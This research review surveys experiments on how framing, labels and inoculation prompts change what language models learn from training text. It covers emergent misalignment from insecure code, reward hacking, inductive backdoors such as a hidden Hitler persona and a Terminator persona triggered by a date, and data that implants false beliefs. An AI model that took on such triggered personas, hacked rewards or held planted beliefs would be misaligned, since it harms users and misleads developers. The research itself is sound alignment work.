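Human readers often miss irony that has no marker. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Kruger, Epley and colleagues had people send each other sincere and sarcastic statements by voice or email. Senders expected recipients to interpret about 78% correctly. Recipients interpreted about 73% correctly when they heard the statements and 56% when they read them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The senders knew what they meant and overestimated how much of it their words conveyed.

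People's own opinions also affect how they interpret irony. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) studied reactions to Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a conservative television host. Conservative viewers found him as funny as liberal viewers did, but were more likely to think that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

Even a perfect reader could not always recognise satire. If a satirist imitates sincere authors so well that both are equally likely to write a given text, then by Bayes' rule, reading the text should not change a reader's estimate of the odds that it is satire. Suppose that one in a hundred columns defending the strong is satire. A reader of a perfect imitation should then put the chance of satire at 1%, and will be wrong about every satirist who writes that well. If she knows that the author writes satire nine times out of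 ten, she should put it at 90%. Absurd details such as the boathouse help because sincere authors rarely include them, but they help less where sincere authors have started writing absurd things. A more capable model can pick up fainter clues, but it cannot identify the author of an unsigned text that contains none.

### Reported beliefs and facts

When someone reports a belief, the reader has to record that the person holds it without accepting it as true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact*, tested this with 13,000 questions on 24 models. In one task, a user states a belief and then asks whether she holds it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

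The newer models in the study, including these two, averaged 95% on false beliefs attributed to a third person but 62.6% on false beliefs stated in the first person. This suggests that they can separate a belief from a fact but often fail to when a user states the belief. Developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, so a model may answer "no" to reject the claim when it should be reporting what the user believes. Both named models are now well over a year old, so their scores are not a measure of current assistants.

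Models also have to distinguish reports from opinions in their own writing. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, put 104 questions to eight models from five companies. One prompt asked what experts generally hold, and another asked for the model's personal position. Two other language models labelled each sentence of the replies as a report, the speaker's own stance, or filler. General ability did not predict how far a model shifted from reporting to taking a stance. A fairly small open model roughly tied with the strongest commercial ones, and one company's flagship scored below the same company's cheaper model.

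Liu and Ren found that phrases such as "I think" could become more or less common without a matching change in how much of the reply expressed a stance, so counting these phrases would be a poor way to measure commitment. Their alternative relies on language models to tell reporting from endorsing, an ability that the other tests call into question, and the study had no human labels to check the models' judgments against.

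### From reading to training

All of these tests ask the model a question, which can prompt it to attend to the distinction being tested. GPT-4 gave different answers about the same rebuttals depending on the question, and its answers improved when the prompt explained what to look for. Pretraining includes no such question, so even if a model can draw the distinction when asked, this may have little effect on how its weights change during training.

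Researchers could test whether recognising an author's stance keeps a model from adopting values the author rejects. They could sort passages by whether the model identifies the stance correctly, then fine-tune one copy of the model on the passages it read correctly and another on those it misread. If recognition helps, the first copy should adopt fewer of the rejected values. The two sets would need to state similar values equally often and have equally clear frames. Otherwise, differences between the passages could explain any difference between the copies.

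## Fine-tuning experiments that keep the content and change the frame

To test whether a frame keeps a model from adopting what it trains on, researchers can fine-tune copies of the model on the same answers, change only the surrounding text, and compare how the copies behave. The best-known comparison of this kind uses computer code instead of value statements.

### Insecure code with and without a request

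In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do with one wish, and had another language model grade the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned. The fine-tuned models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training answers contained only code. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks, the share of misaligned answers rose to 65%.

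Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on computer security. Models fine-tuned on either dataset did not become broadly misaligned.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the educational version wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. The request did change how the models behaved outside programming. This fits Marks and colleagues' account, in which training examples are evidence about the assistant's character.

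But the control is weaker evidence about quotation than about role-play, because the user's request makes the answer appropriate, as it does when the chatbot plays a warlord. Nobody in either dataset quotes, mocks or supposes anything, and code is not a value statement.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the educational control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the plain questions. They then put each question inside a message about preparing materials for a class, which added that the answer would contain no intentional errors and was for legitimate purposes only. With this wrapper, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. So in GPT-4.1, at least, training with the educational frame still produced some misalignment, which appeared when a new question resembled that frame.

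### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

The educational control suggests a general method for training on data that has an unwanted trait. The developer fine-tunes the model on the data with an added instruction to show the trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues (October 2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published this method, called inoculation prompting, in separate papers that are both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

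Tan and colleagues trained a small model on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When each training example began with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish", the model mostly learned only the capitals. Tested with a request to be concise, it answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, although it had never trained on a capitalised English answer. With only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, it did so 35% of the time. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation at least 96% of the time in both tests.

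Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction removed nearly all the broad misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code without it. The same instruction also worked for a dataset of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its author wanted, for example by writing a program that only recognises the test cases.

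The instruction also worked for a dataset in which the assistant states unpopular tastes, such as a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. This dataset is the closest in these experiments to plain statements of value. The answers aren't cruel, but training GPT-4.1 on them made it give misaligned answers to the eight questions, while training on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model interprets the odd answers as malicious, and that the instruction accounts for the apparent malice. The instruction largely protected the model against the trait it named, removing most of the misalignment, but the model kept the tastes and still chose the unpopular option much more often than before training.

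An instruction describing subtle errors in the model's code prevented misalignment, but a similar one describing the model only as writing code for users did not. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that when the instruction already makes the trait likely, the training answers are less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general.

They tested the idea with two invented characters. They first trained a small model to answer in German when its instructions said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when they said "You are Bob". Then they trained it on German answers alone. If the instruction in this second stage was the usual one about being a helpful assistant, the model started speaking German as Bob too. If the instruction was "You are Alice", Bob went on speaking Spanish. But when the researchers skipped the first stage, the name Alice gave no protection, because the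 model had no reason to expect German from her. (A version in which Alice wrote in capitals instead of German worked less well.)

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four other problems. In one, they trained a small pretrained model on coding answers that were all reward hacks. With two of the four instructions tested, the model solved more coding problems correctly after training than before. In another, they trained on about 24,000 replies, selected for being both persuasive and toxic, from a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's minds. This is the only one of these datasets in which real people expressed their own hostility. Four of the five instructions made the trained model less abusive than ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than milder wording, while an instruction to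 write something that would trigger a moderation program did not work.

They also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. In four of five cases, the instructions that brought it out most strongly tended to protect best, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This supports the surprise explanation. In the fifth case, the pretrained model with the coding answers, none of the instructions made the model hack before fine-tuning, so they should not have made the hacks less surprising, but they still protected it. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instructions during fine-tuning, and the protection began then.

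Small changes in wording could weaken the effect. When a user proposed an answer to a maths problem, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" helped prevent the model from learning to flatter users, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that an instruction added during training can prevent a model from learning a preference even if it misdescribes the speaker's attitude. A model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and training another model on these lists raised how often it named owls as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Adding an instruction to love owls during training prevented this increase, and an instruction to hate owls worked equally well. An instruction to love birds did not help. The word "owl" seems to have been enough in this case, whichever attitude came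 with it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to reward-hack during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved more broadly. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting, which in this case meant telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable, reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75–90%. They also report that Anthropic had begun using the technique to train Claude.

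### When the trait comes back

Inoculation prompting can leave a trait in the model that some prompts still trigger. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it under several others. It gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The highest rate across all the instructions they tried was 31%, although these included the inoculation prompt itself, which is an explicit instruction to be malicious.

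A second test used data from another paper by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). The dataset has 90 questions about the assistant's life and tastes, with answers that fit Adolf Hitler. For example, the assistant names Wagner as its favourite composer. Each of these questions also asks for the answer in an unusual format. The dataset includes 3,000 ordinary examples without that request. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for the unusual format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and became more misaligned in general.

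Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Once the instruction was removed, the model rarely or never called itself Hitler in the special format in nine of ten training runs. When they restored the instruction, it did so nearly 100% of the time, far more often than the model trained without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the character back in some runs, at rates of up to 90%, and had no effect in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring him back. An inoculation prompt about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century suppressed the character in every run, and he returned only under very similar instructions.

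Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts. A toy calculation shows how the two could come apart. Let c be 1 when a certain cue is in the prompt and 0 when it is not, and let:

log-odds of a bad reply = a + b × c

Here a is the general tendency and b is the part tied to the cue. If all the bad training answers come with the cue, raising either number makes those answers more likely. Each training step then raises both equally, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the current chance of a bad answer. Suppose training stops when the log-odds with the cue reach 3.

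| Model | a | b | Bad replies with the cue | Bad replies without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| After bad answers alone | −1 | 4 | 95% | 27% |
| After bad answers mixed with harmless ones that lack the cue | −5 | 8 | 95% | 0.7% |
| After bad answers with a cue that already asks for them | −4 | 7 | 95% | 1.8% |

In the third row, the harmless examples hold a at −5, so training can raise the chance of a bad reply only by increasing b. The last row is inoculation, with a cue that already has a b of 6 before training. The chance of a bad reply with the cue therefore starts at 73%, so training needs to change little. In both rows, bad replies are very rare in a test without the cue. If a new prompt shares half of the cue's features, so that c is 0.5, the chances of a bad reply are 27% and 38%. This could be why a prompt with the opposite meaning but some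 of the same words can bring a trait back.

The third row covers another common remedy, mixing bad data with good. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and found that at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the plain questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. An instruction to write the answer as Python code raised the rate to 25.0%. The rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, reduced the rate under the same instruction to 0.41%.

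The topic of a conversation can also act as a cue. In a set of recipes, Dubiński and colleagues made every fish dish poisonous and every other dish safe. After training on a mixture with 20% fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. No quotation marks or speakers' names separated the poisonous recipes from the safe ones, so the subject itself had served as the frame.

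Anthropic's setting differs from these experiments in ways that may help. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, generated under the instruction, and it should assign them a higher probability than another model's answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this with wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers gave 11.6% misaligned replies when given the inoculation prompt again, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect.

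Adding written reasoning to the training examples also reduced misalignment. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on wrong answers led to 18.4% misaligned replies under the original prompt. The rate was 3.1% when the examples included reasoning, such as a note that the user wanted an incorrect answer. This may work because the reasoning repeats the frame right before the answer. But the rate was also lower, at 6.3%, when the reasoning was deleted and only its empty markers remained, so part of the improvement has some other cause.

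Neither change removed the effect entirely. MacDiarmid and colleagues had a similar result in a more realistic setting. After they gave reward-hacking models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks on its own.

Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates the behaviour with bad characters. The rates under the original prompts fit this, with nearly 100% for Hitler, up to 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for wrong trivia answers. But the three experiments also differ in their data and training, and the Hitler rate is how often the model gave Hitler's name, while the other two are rates of misaligned answers.

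### The good Terminator and the bad one

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* also describes a model whose values inverted although its training data contained only good conduct. In the film *The Terminator*, a machine travels back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor. In the sequel, a machine of the same type, played by the same actor, protects her son. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals matching the second machine's. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the first machine's murderous goals.

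The fine-tuning data contained no murderous goals, so a developer who read every example would have found nothing to remove. Fine-tuning made the assistant act as the Terminator, but the model must have got the character's goals, and which values he has in which year, from what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

The experiment also shows that a model can recognise a villain without refusing to act like one. To flip in this way, the model had to know from the films which machine is the villain and when his story takes place. Similarly, a model could learn from a hundred reviews that Lord Harrow is a monster. That knowledge would be harmless unless later training cast the assistant as Harrow, in which case the model would use it to behave like him.

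This partly supports Nardo's argument that a well-behaved character makes its opposite easy to reach, since a date alone switched the model from protector to killer. But the films contain an evil double with the same name and face, which most characters do not have. The model also needed a cue to switch, whereas Nardo expected characters to turn without one in long conversations.

### Training on first-person reactions

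Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, changed the frame around statements that are closer to values than code is. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a few core beliefs about oneself, such as being worthless or incapable, shape how a person reacts to events, what she notices, how she explains things and whether she tries.

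The researchers chose three negative beliefs (that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 brief reactions to 173 everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who held it. Almost none of the reactions named the belief. The researchers then fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. The events and instructions were the same throughout, so only the reactions differed.

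The researchers tested the models with a questionnaire of 96 situations written by clinicians. Each situation has six possible replies, one for each belief, and the reply with the highest average log-probability per token counts as the model's choice. The main results cover five kinds of question that did not appear in training, such as how a person copes or why she thinks something happened. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, which matches chance. After training, they chose the trained belief 31–41% of the time. Training on emotionally neutral replies did not have this effect.

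The beliefs also changed how models behaved on other tasks. Wu and colleagues gave the models factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. On questions that both versions could answer correctly without that option, models trained to react like an incapable person gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as models trained on the opposite belief. Models trained on worthlessness were less likely to say what they needed. However, at most 0.1% of their answers to the emergent misalignment questions were misaligned, compared with 8.9–17.4% for models trained on bad medical advice and similar data. So a model can take on a specific belief from first-person text without becoming broadly misaligned.

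To test the frame, Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways to three of the models. The figures are the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model chose the trained belief:

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: …") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own record of its thoughts | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
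| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the sentences to Sam removed only a fifth to a quarter of the effect. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam somewhat more than their answers about themselves, so they learned whose thoughts these were. Their judgements about Jordan, who was not in the training data, changed about as much. The worksheet comes closest to marking the sentences as mistaken, because therapists use such worksheets to help patients question their thoughts. It still left 51–61% of the effect.

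This is evidence that quoting a statement only partly prevents a model from adopting it, but the presentations differed in format as well as in speaker. The model's own thought record also had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so the speaker alone cannot explain the results. The training and the main test also told the model to be an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers removed that instruction or replaced it with the usual one for an assistant, models trained on their own replies kept 44–88% of the effect. Wu and colleagues do not report this check for Sam's thoughts or the worksheet, so it is unknown how much of a quoted belief carries over to the default persona.

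The questionnaire may also be detecting only that a model has come to favour gloomy sentences of a certain type, whatever the question. Subtracting each reply's score after the prompt "Say something" reduced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B from about 22 points to 6.1, and the effect was no longer specific to the trained belief. The "I don't know" result is harder to explain this way, because the phrase was rare in the training replies.

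Wu and colleagues also compared training with a persona prompt, which describes the character's beliefs to an untrained model. They tried five such prompts, from a single sentence to a full description with 32 example replies. With the best prompt for each model, the increase was 6.7 to 21.4 points, close to the increase from training. Prompts also reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, where only training made the model more inclined to answer "I don't know" or to stop after being told it was wrong.

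The effect of training on the particular belief remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how closely each reply's wording resembled the training text and the trained belief's own reply. With a persona description in the prompt, the same adjustment reduced the effect to almost nothing, which suggests that the prompted model mostly picked replies that sounded like the character. But the description named some of the habits that the questionnaire covers, so the comparison is uneven. The effects of training also stay in the network, whereas a developer can delete a prompt.

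### Training on a character's answers

None of these experiments trained a model on lines spoken by a fictional villain like Lord Harrow while varying the frame. Sturgeon and colleagues came closest, using both prompting and fine-tuning to have models play historical figures. For each of 15 personas, such as Darwin, they fine-tuned models on 300 answers in character. With just a persona prompt, Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself as the character, but its answers to broad questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, scored 59 out of 100 for staying in character. After fine-tuning, the score was 87.

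The fine-tuned models did not hold firmly to the characters' beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues made each model assert something false that the person would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light, and then replied that many experts disagree. The Llama model stood by the claim 14% of the time. A more thorough method of character training, in which the model also learns from a written description of the character and from the character's reflections on itself, raised this to 62%. A model with emergent misalignment defended the false claims in its own test, many of them about historical atrocities, 56% of the time. The researchers also measured the models' internal activity and found that fine-tuning on answers changed little.

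Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found a broad change after training on a similar number of replies, but they tested a different kind of belief. Pretraining data contains much evidence against the ether and very little about whether the assistant is capable, so a few hundred replies can more easily change a model's belief about the assistant. Values may be more like beliefs about the assistant, since no experiment could refute the claim that the weak exist to serve the strong. However, Wu and colleagues did not challenge their models with contrary evidence, and those beliefs might have been just as easy to reverse.

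Sturgeon and colleagues also kept the persona prompt in place when they tested the fine-tuned models, so their results show how the model plays Darwin after training, but not whether the assistant expresses Darwin's opinions without that prompt.

### What the designs hold fixed

The experiments differ in how well they isolate the frame:

| Experiment | Training answers | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
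| Insecure code for a class | Same | The user's request | Broad misalignment nearly disappears from ordinary questions |
| Inoculation prompting | Same, apart from those the model writes itself | An added instruction | Large reduction, but some prompts bring the trait back |
| First-person reactions | Same sentences | The speaker and the format | 51–81% of the effect remains |
| Poisonous fish recipes | Harmful or harmless, depending on the topic | The topic | Misalignment appears only in conversations about the sea or fish |
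| The good Terminator | One set of good conduct | The year given at test time | The goals invert |
| Historical figures | Differ between methods | How the model learns the character | Answers in character, weakly defended |

The first three rows are the best evidence about frames, but their results seem to conflict. A request or an instruction removed most of the unwanted effect in ordinary use, while attributing the same sentences to Sam removed much less. This is probably due in part to differences between the tests. To show up as emergent misalignment, the effect has to spread from code to questions about money or gender roles, whereas the questionnaire elicits the kind of first-person reply that the model has just trained on. A frame may be better at stopping a trait from spreading to contexts unlike the training data than to similar ones. The tastes that survived the "malicious, evil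 assistant" instruction also suggest this.

The frames also differ in how much they help the model predict what follows. A request for insecure code makes insecure code likely, so the answer is easy to predict. "Sam thought:" gives no information about what Sam thinks of himself. At the start of training, Sam is in the same position as Alice was for the model that had never learned she spoke German, and her name did not protect that model. If this explanation is right, a frame such as "Sam, who wrongly believes that he is useless, thought:" should protect a model much better. Harrow's speeches should also do more harm in the novel's opening chapters, where "he said" could introduce anyone, than in the later ones, where the reader knows what to expect from him.

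## Experiments that label the source or standing of training text

Sam's name gave a model little protection, but a label can give more if the model has learned what usually goes with it. Researchers have labelled training texts by source, or as unreliable or unwanted, to test whether models learn the label along with the content.

### Learning which source to believe

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), the paper with the German-speaking chatbot Pangolin, tested this with two invented news sources. The training data described each of 60 invented chatbots under the name TechNews and again under BusinessNews, and the two sources disagreed about what the chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one of the two sources. The share that agreed with TechNews was its reliability. The researchers fine-tuned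 GPT-3, a model from 2020, on all of this, then asked it what the other 20 chatbots did.

When TechNews was 100%, 90% or 75% reliable, the model gave TechNews's version 98%, 100% and 92% of the time, respectively. When the two sources were equally reliable, it did so 60% of the time. The data contained no statement about which source to trust, so the model must have learned this from how often each source matched the unlabelled text.

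GPT-3 only had to repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to act the way the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive. GPT-3 had also trained on both versions together, so the experiment shows which version it repeated, but not whether a source's record changes what a model learns from that source's later statements.

### A tag that changes later learning

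In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model in two stages. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. The tags were random strings, so they meant nothing to the model at first.

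In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and, as separate examples, on questions and answers about the aliases. Under one tag, the answers always fitted the definitions. Under the other tag they never did, so a definition might identify abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. Nothing in this stage contradicted them, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable.

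When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definitions had come with the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with different strings. The model had learned to predict the definitions under both tags almost equally well, so the tag affected how much it used a definition to answer other questions.

A short calculation shows how this is possible. The gradient of a text's log-probability is the list of changes to the network's numbers that would raise it fastest. If η is the size of a small training step on a definition, then:

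change in log P(answer) ≈ η × gradient of log P(definition) · gradient of log P(answer)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the two gradients point in unrelated directions, the model can learn the definition without changing its answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first stage, a definition's gradient was more similar to its answer's gradient when the definition had the reliable tag, even if the model had not yet trained on that definition. They don't know what causes this.

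They also trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity while it processed a question, which tag had come with the alias. The classifier failed for definitions in the standard word order, so the model probably did not answer by recalling that a definition came from a bad source and rejecting it.

Further tests showed how far the model relied on the tag:

- When the tag predicted reliability 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on the evidence. It was more inclined to accept a definition that the answers contradicted, if it had the reliable tag, than one that the answers supported under the unreliable tag.
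- On direct questions about who an alias was, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen before, had more effect than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. The first stage may have taught the model to discount one tag more than to trust the other.
- The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. It also depended on word order, and mostly disappeared unless the person's name came last.

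All of these experiments used small artificial datasets, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues left open whether the same thing happens with the text developers train on.

### Saying in words that a text is false

A disclaimer in plain English can be a weaker label than a random string. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model on definitions alone, with "is" and "is not" as the two tags. The "is" definitions had more effect than the "is not" definitions on direct questions about who an alias was, but not on questions about such things as the person's country.

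*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a similar result with longer texts. The researchers fine-tuned models on machine-written documents that supported false claims. Each document opened with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised that the documents were false, but training on them could still make the models believe the claims more. This is direct evidence that a model can recognise a frame when asked and still adopt claims that the frame marks as false. Clear signs of falsehood weakened the implanted beliefs only when the claims were egregious.

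In one variation that did prevent the beliefs, the researchers instructed the model during training to pretend to the user that the facts were true, then removed the instruction for the test. This resembles inoculation prompting, because the instruction already accounts for the false statements. A notice that a document is false doesn't help a model predict which false claims follow. But in the experiment with aliases, the answers contradicted the definitions marked with the unreliable tag, so learning what the tag meant could help the model predict them.

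Models also make uneven use of labels that appear only in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when invented sources contradicted one another, models preferred the ones that sounded more credible. But in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models received hints on multiple-choice questions along with a statement of how accurate the hints were. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time gives no information, and one that is right 0% of the time rules its option out. Both models still moved substantially towards the hinted answer at each of these stated accuracies, and they moved more at a stated accuracy of 1% than at 5%.

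Training can also make a model more confident in false statements that appear inside a tag. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained to accept statements inside a certain tag stuck to false tagged statements in 47–55% of conversations in which the user objected, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The trained models' internal activity showed almost no sign that these statements were false, but clear signs that false statements outside the tag were.

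### Marking every sentence as good or bad

Developers may care less about what a model believes than about what it writes. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, therefore added labels throughout pretraining, a method called conditional training. They split each document into segments, which were sentences in ordinary text and lines in computer code. An automatic scorer rated each segment, and a special token marked it as good if the score reached a threshold and as bad otherwise. With xᵢ for a segment and cᵢ for its mark, the model trained to maximize:

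log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

The researchers started the model with the good token when they generated text. The model had also trained on the bad segments and could learn facts and grammar from them, but it had learned to predict such segments after the other token. In the weighted sum over speakers, the good token raises the weight of those who write acceptable sentences.

The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In the main test, the scorer was a classifier that estimated how likely a sentence was to be toxic. Text from an ordinarily trained model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, while text from the conditional model averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth of that. The method also reduced how often models wrote personal information, such as email addresses, and how often their code broke the rules of a style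 guide.

Removing the worst documents was a strong alternative and gave the best scores for code style, but it made the models less capable in two of the three tests. Conditional training generally left them about as capable as the ordinary model, except at writing working code.

Labelling worked less well when it started later. On the personal information test, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in roughly the last tenth. The labelled models also remained open to attack. Korbak and colleagues had another model write prompts designed to bring out bad text, and the scores rose over ten rounds without levelling off.

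The good and bad tokens marked whether a sentence was offensive, not whether its author meant it. A classifier that scores one sentence at a time could mark a quoted insult as bad even if the next sentence condemns it. "The weak exist to serve the strong" would pass C4's word filter and would probably also get the good token, in both the pamphlet and the novel.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) replaces the two tokens with a large vocabulary of labels and handles them in a separate part of the network. The part that writes text can use the labels, but the text cannot change how the network represents them, so a user could not alter a label by typing an imitation of it into the conversation. The researchers also splice training texts together so that the earlier text is a poorer guide to what follows, which encourages the model to rely on the labels.

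### Web addresses as labels

A web page's address is an easier label to add, because many corpora already record it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on ten standard tests as one trained normally on 240 billion.

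Putting an address at the start of the prompt also changed what the model produced. With Wikipedia's address, its text was several-fold less toxic than that of an ordinary model given no address. On a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses with suitable names also helped, so the model had learned something about what the words in an address imply.

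The faster learning did not depend on those words. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score was the same. Marking which documents belong together seems to be enough, much as random tags were for Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

A model can also come to depend on labels. When the addresses were kept until the end of training, the model's average score without them was 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found a related problem using artificial texts. Given a short prompt, models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties than models trained without them, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. If the same holds for stance, labelling irony in training could make a model worse at spotting it in a single unlabelled remark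 from the columnist.

The level of detail in the labels also matters. In *Beyond URLs*, a model trained with fine-grained labels before each text needed 60 billion tokens to match the performance that ordinary training reached with 100 billion, while coarse labels did not noticeably speed up training. Both kinds made a document's topic easier to recover from the model's internal activity, so even a coarse label such as "satire" might help a model distinguish satirical texts from others.

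A web address can restore some of the context that text loses in processing. A model could infer from an amateur fiction site's address that Lord Harrow's chapter is probably a story, even without the tag and the comments. A university's address would help much less with *A Modest Proposal*, because universities publish far more sincere essays than satires. The labels in *Step 3.5 Flash* have the same limit because they do not record stance.

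### Tagging and rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined a tag with a more drastic remedy, rewriting the text. They rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. One original page is a bare catalogue entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it shows a painful part of the country's history. The passage they print no longer mentions Duluth or 1920.

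They turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons. To test the results, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on maths problems. That last step often weakens a model's refusals although the problems are harmless. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests:

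| Training text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With the tag as well | about 8% |

Removing everything harmful made the model worse than ordinary training did. Rewriting harmful pages lowered the rate by about 5 points compared with ordinary text, and by about 10 compared with only the safest text. Adding refusals and lessons lowered it by another 13.6 points. These are also rewritten from harmful pages, but they show an assistant refusing or explain why a request is wrong, so they teach more than the original page's context.

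The researchers left the wording of harmful text unchanged but inserted a special token at random points, at a rate of 5% of the text's length, to mark the content as potentially unsafe. Because the tokens were spread throughout the text, a sequence cut from the middle of a long document would still contain the warning.

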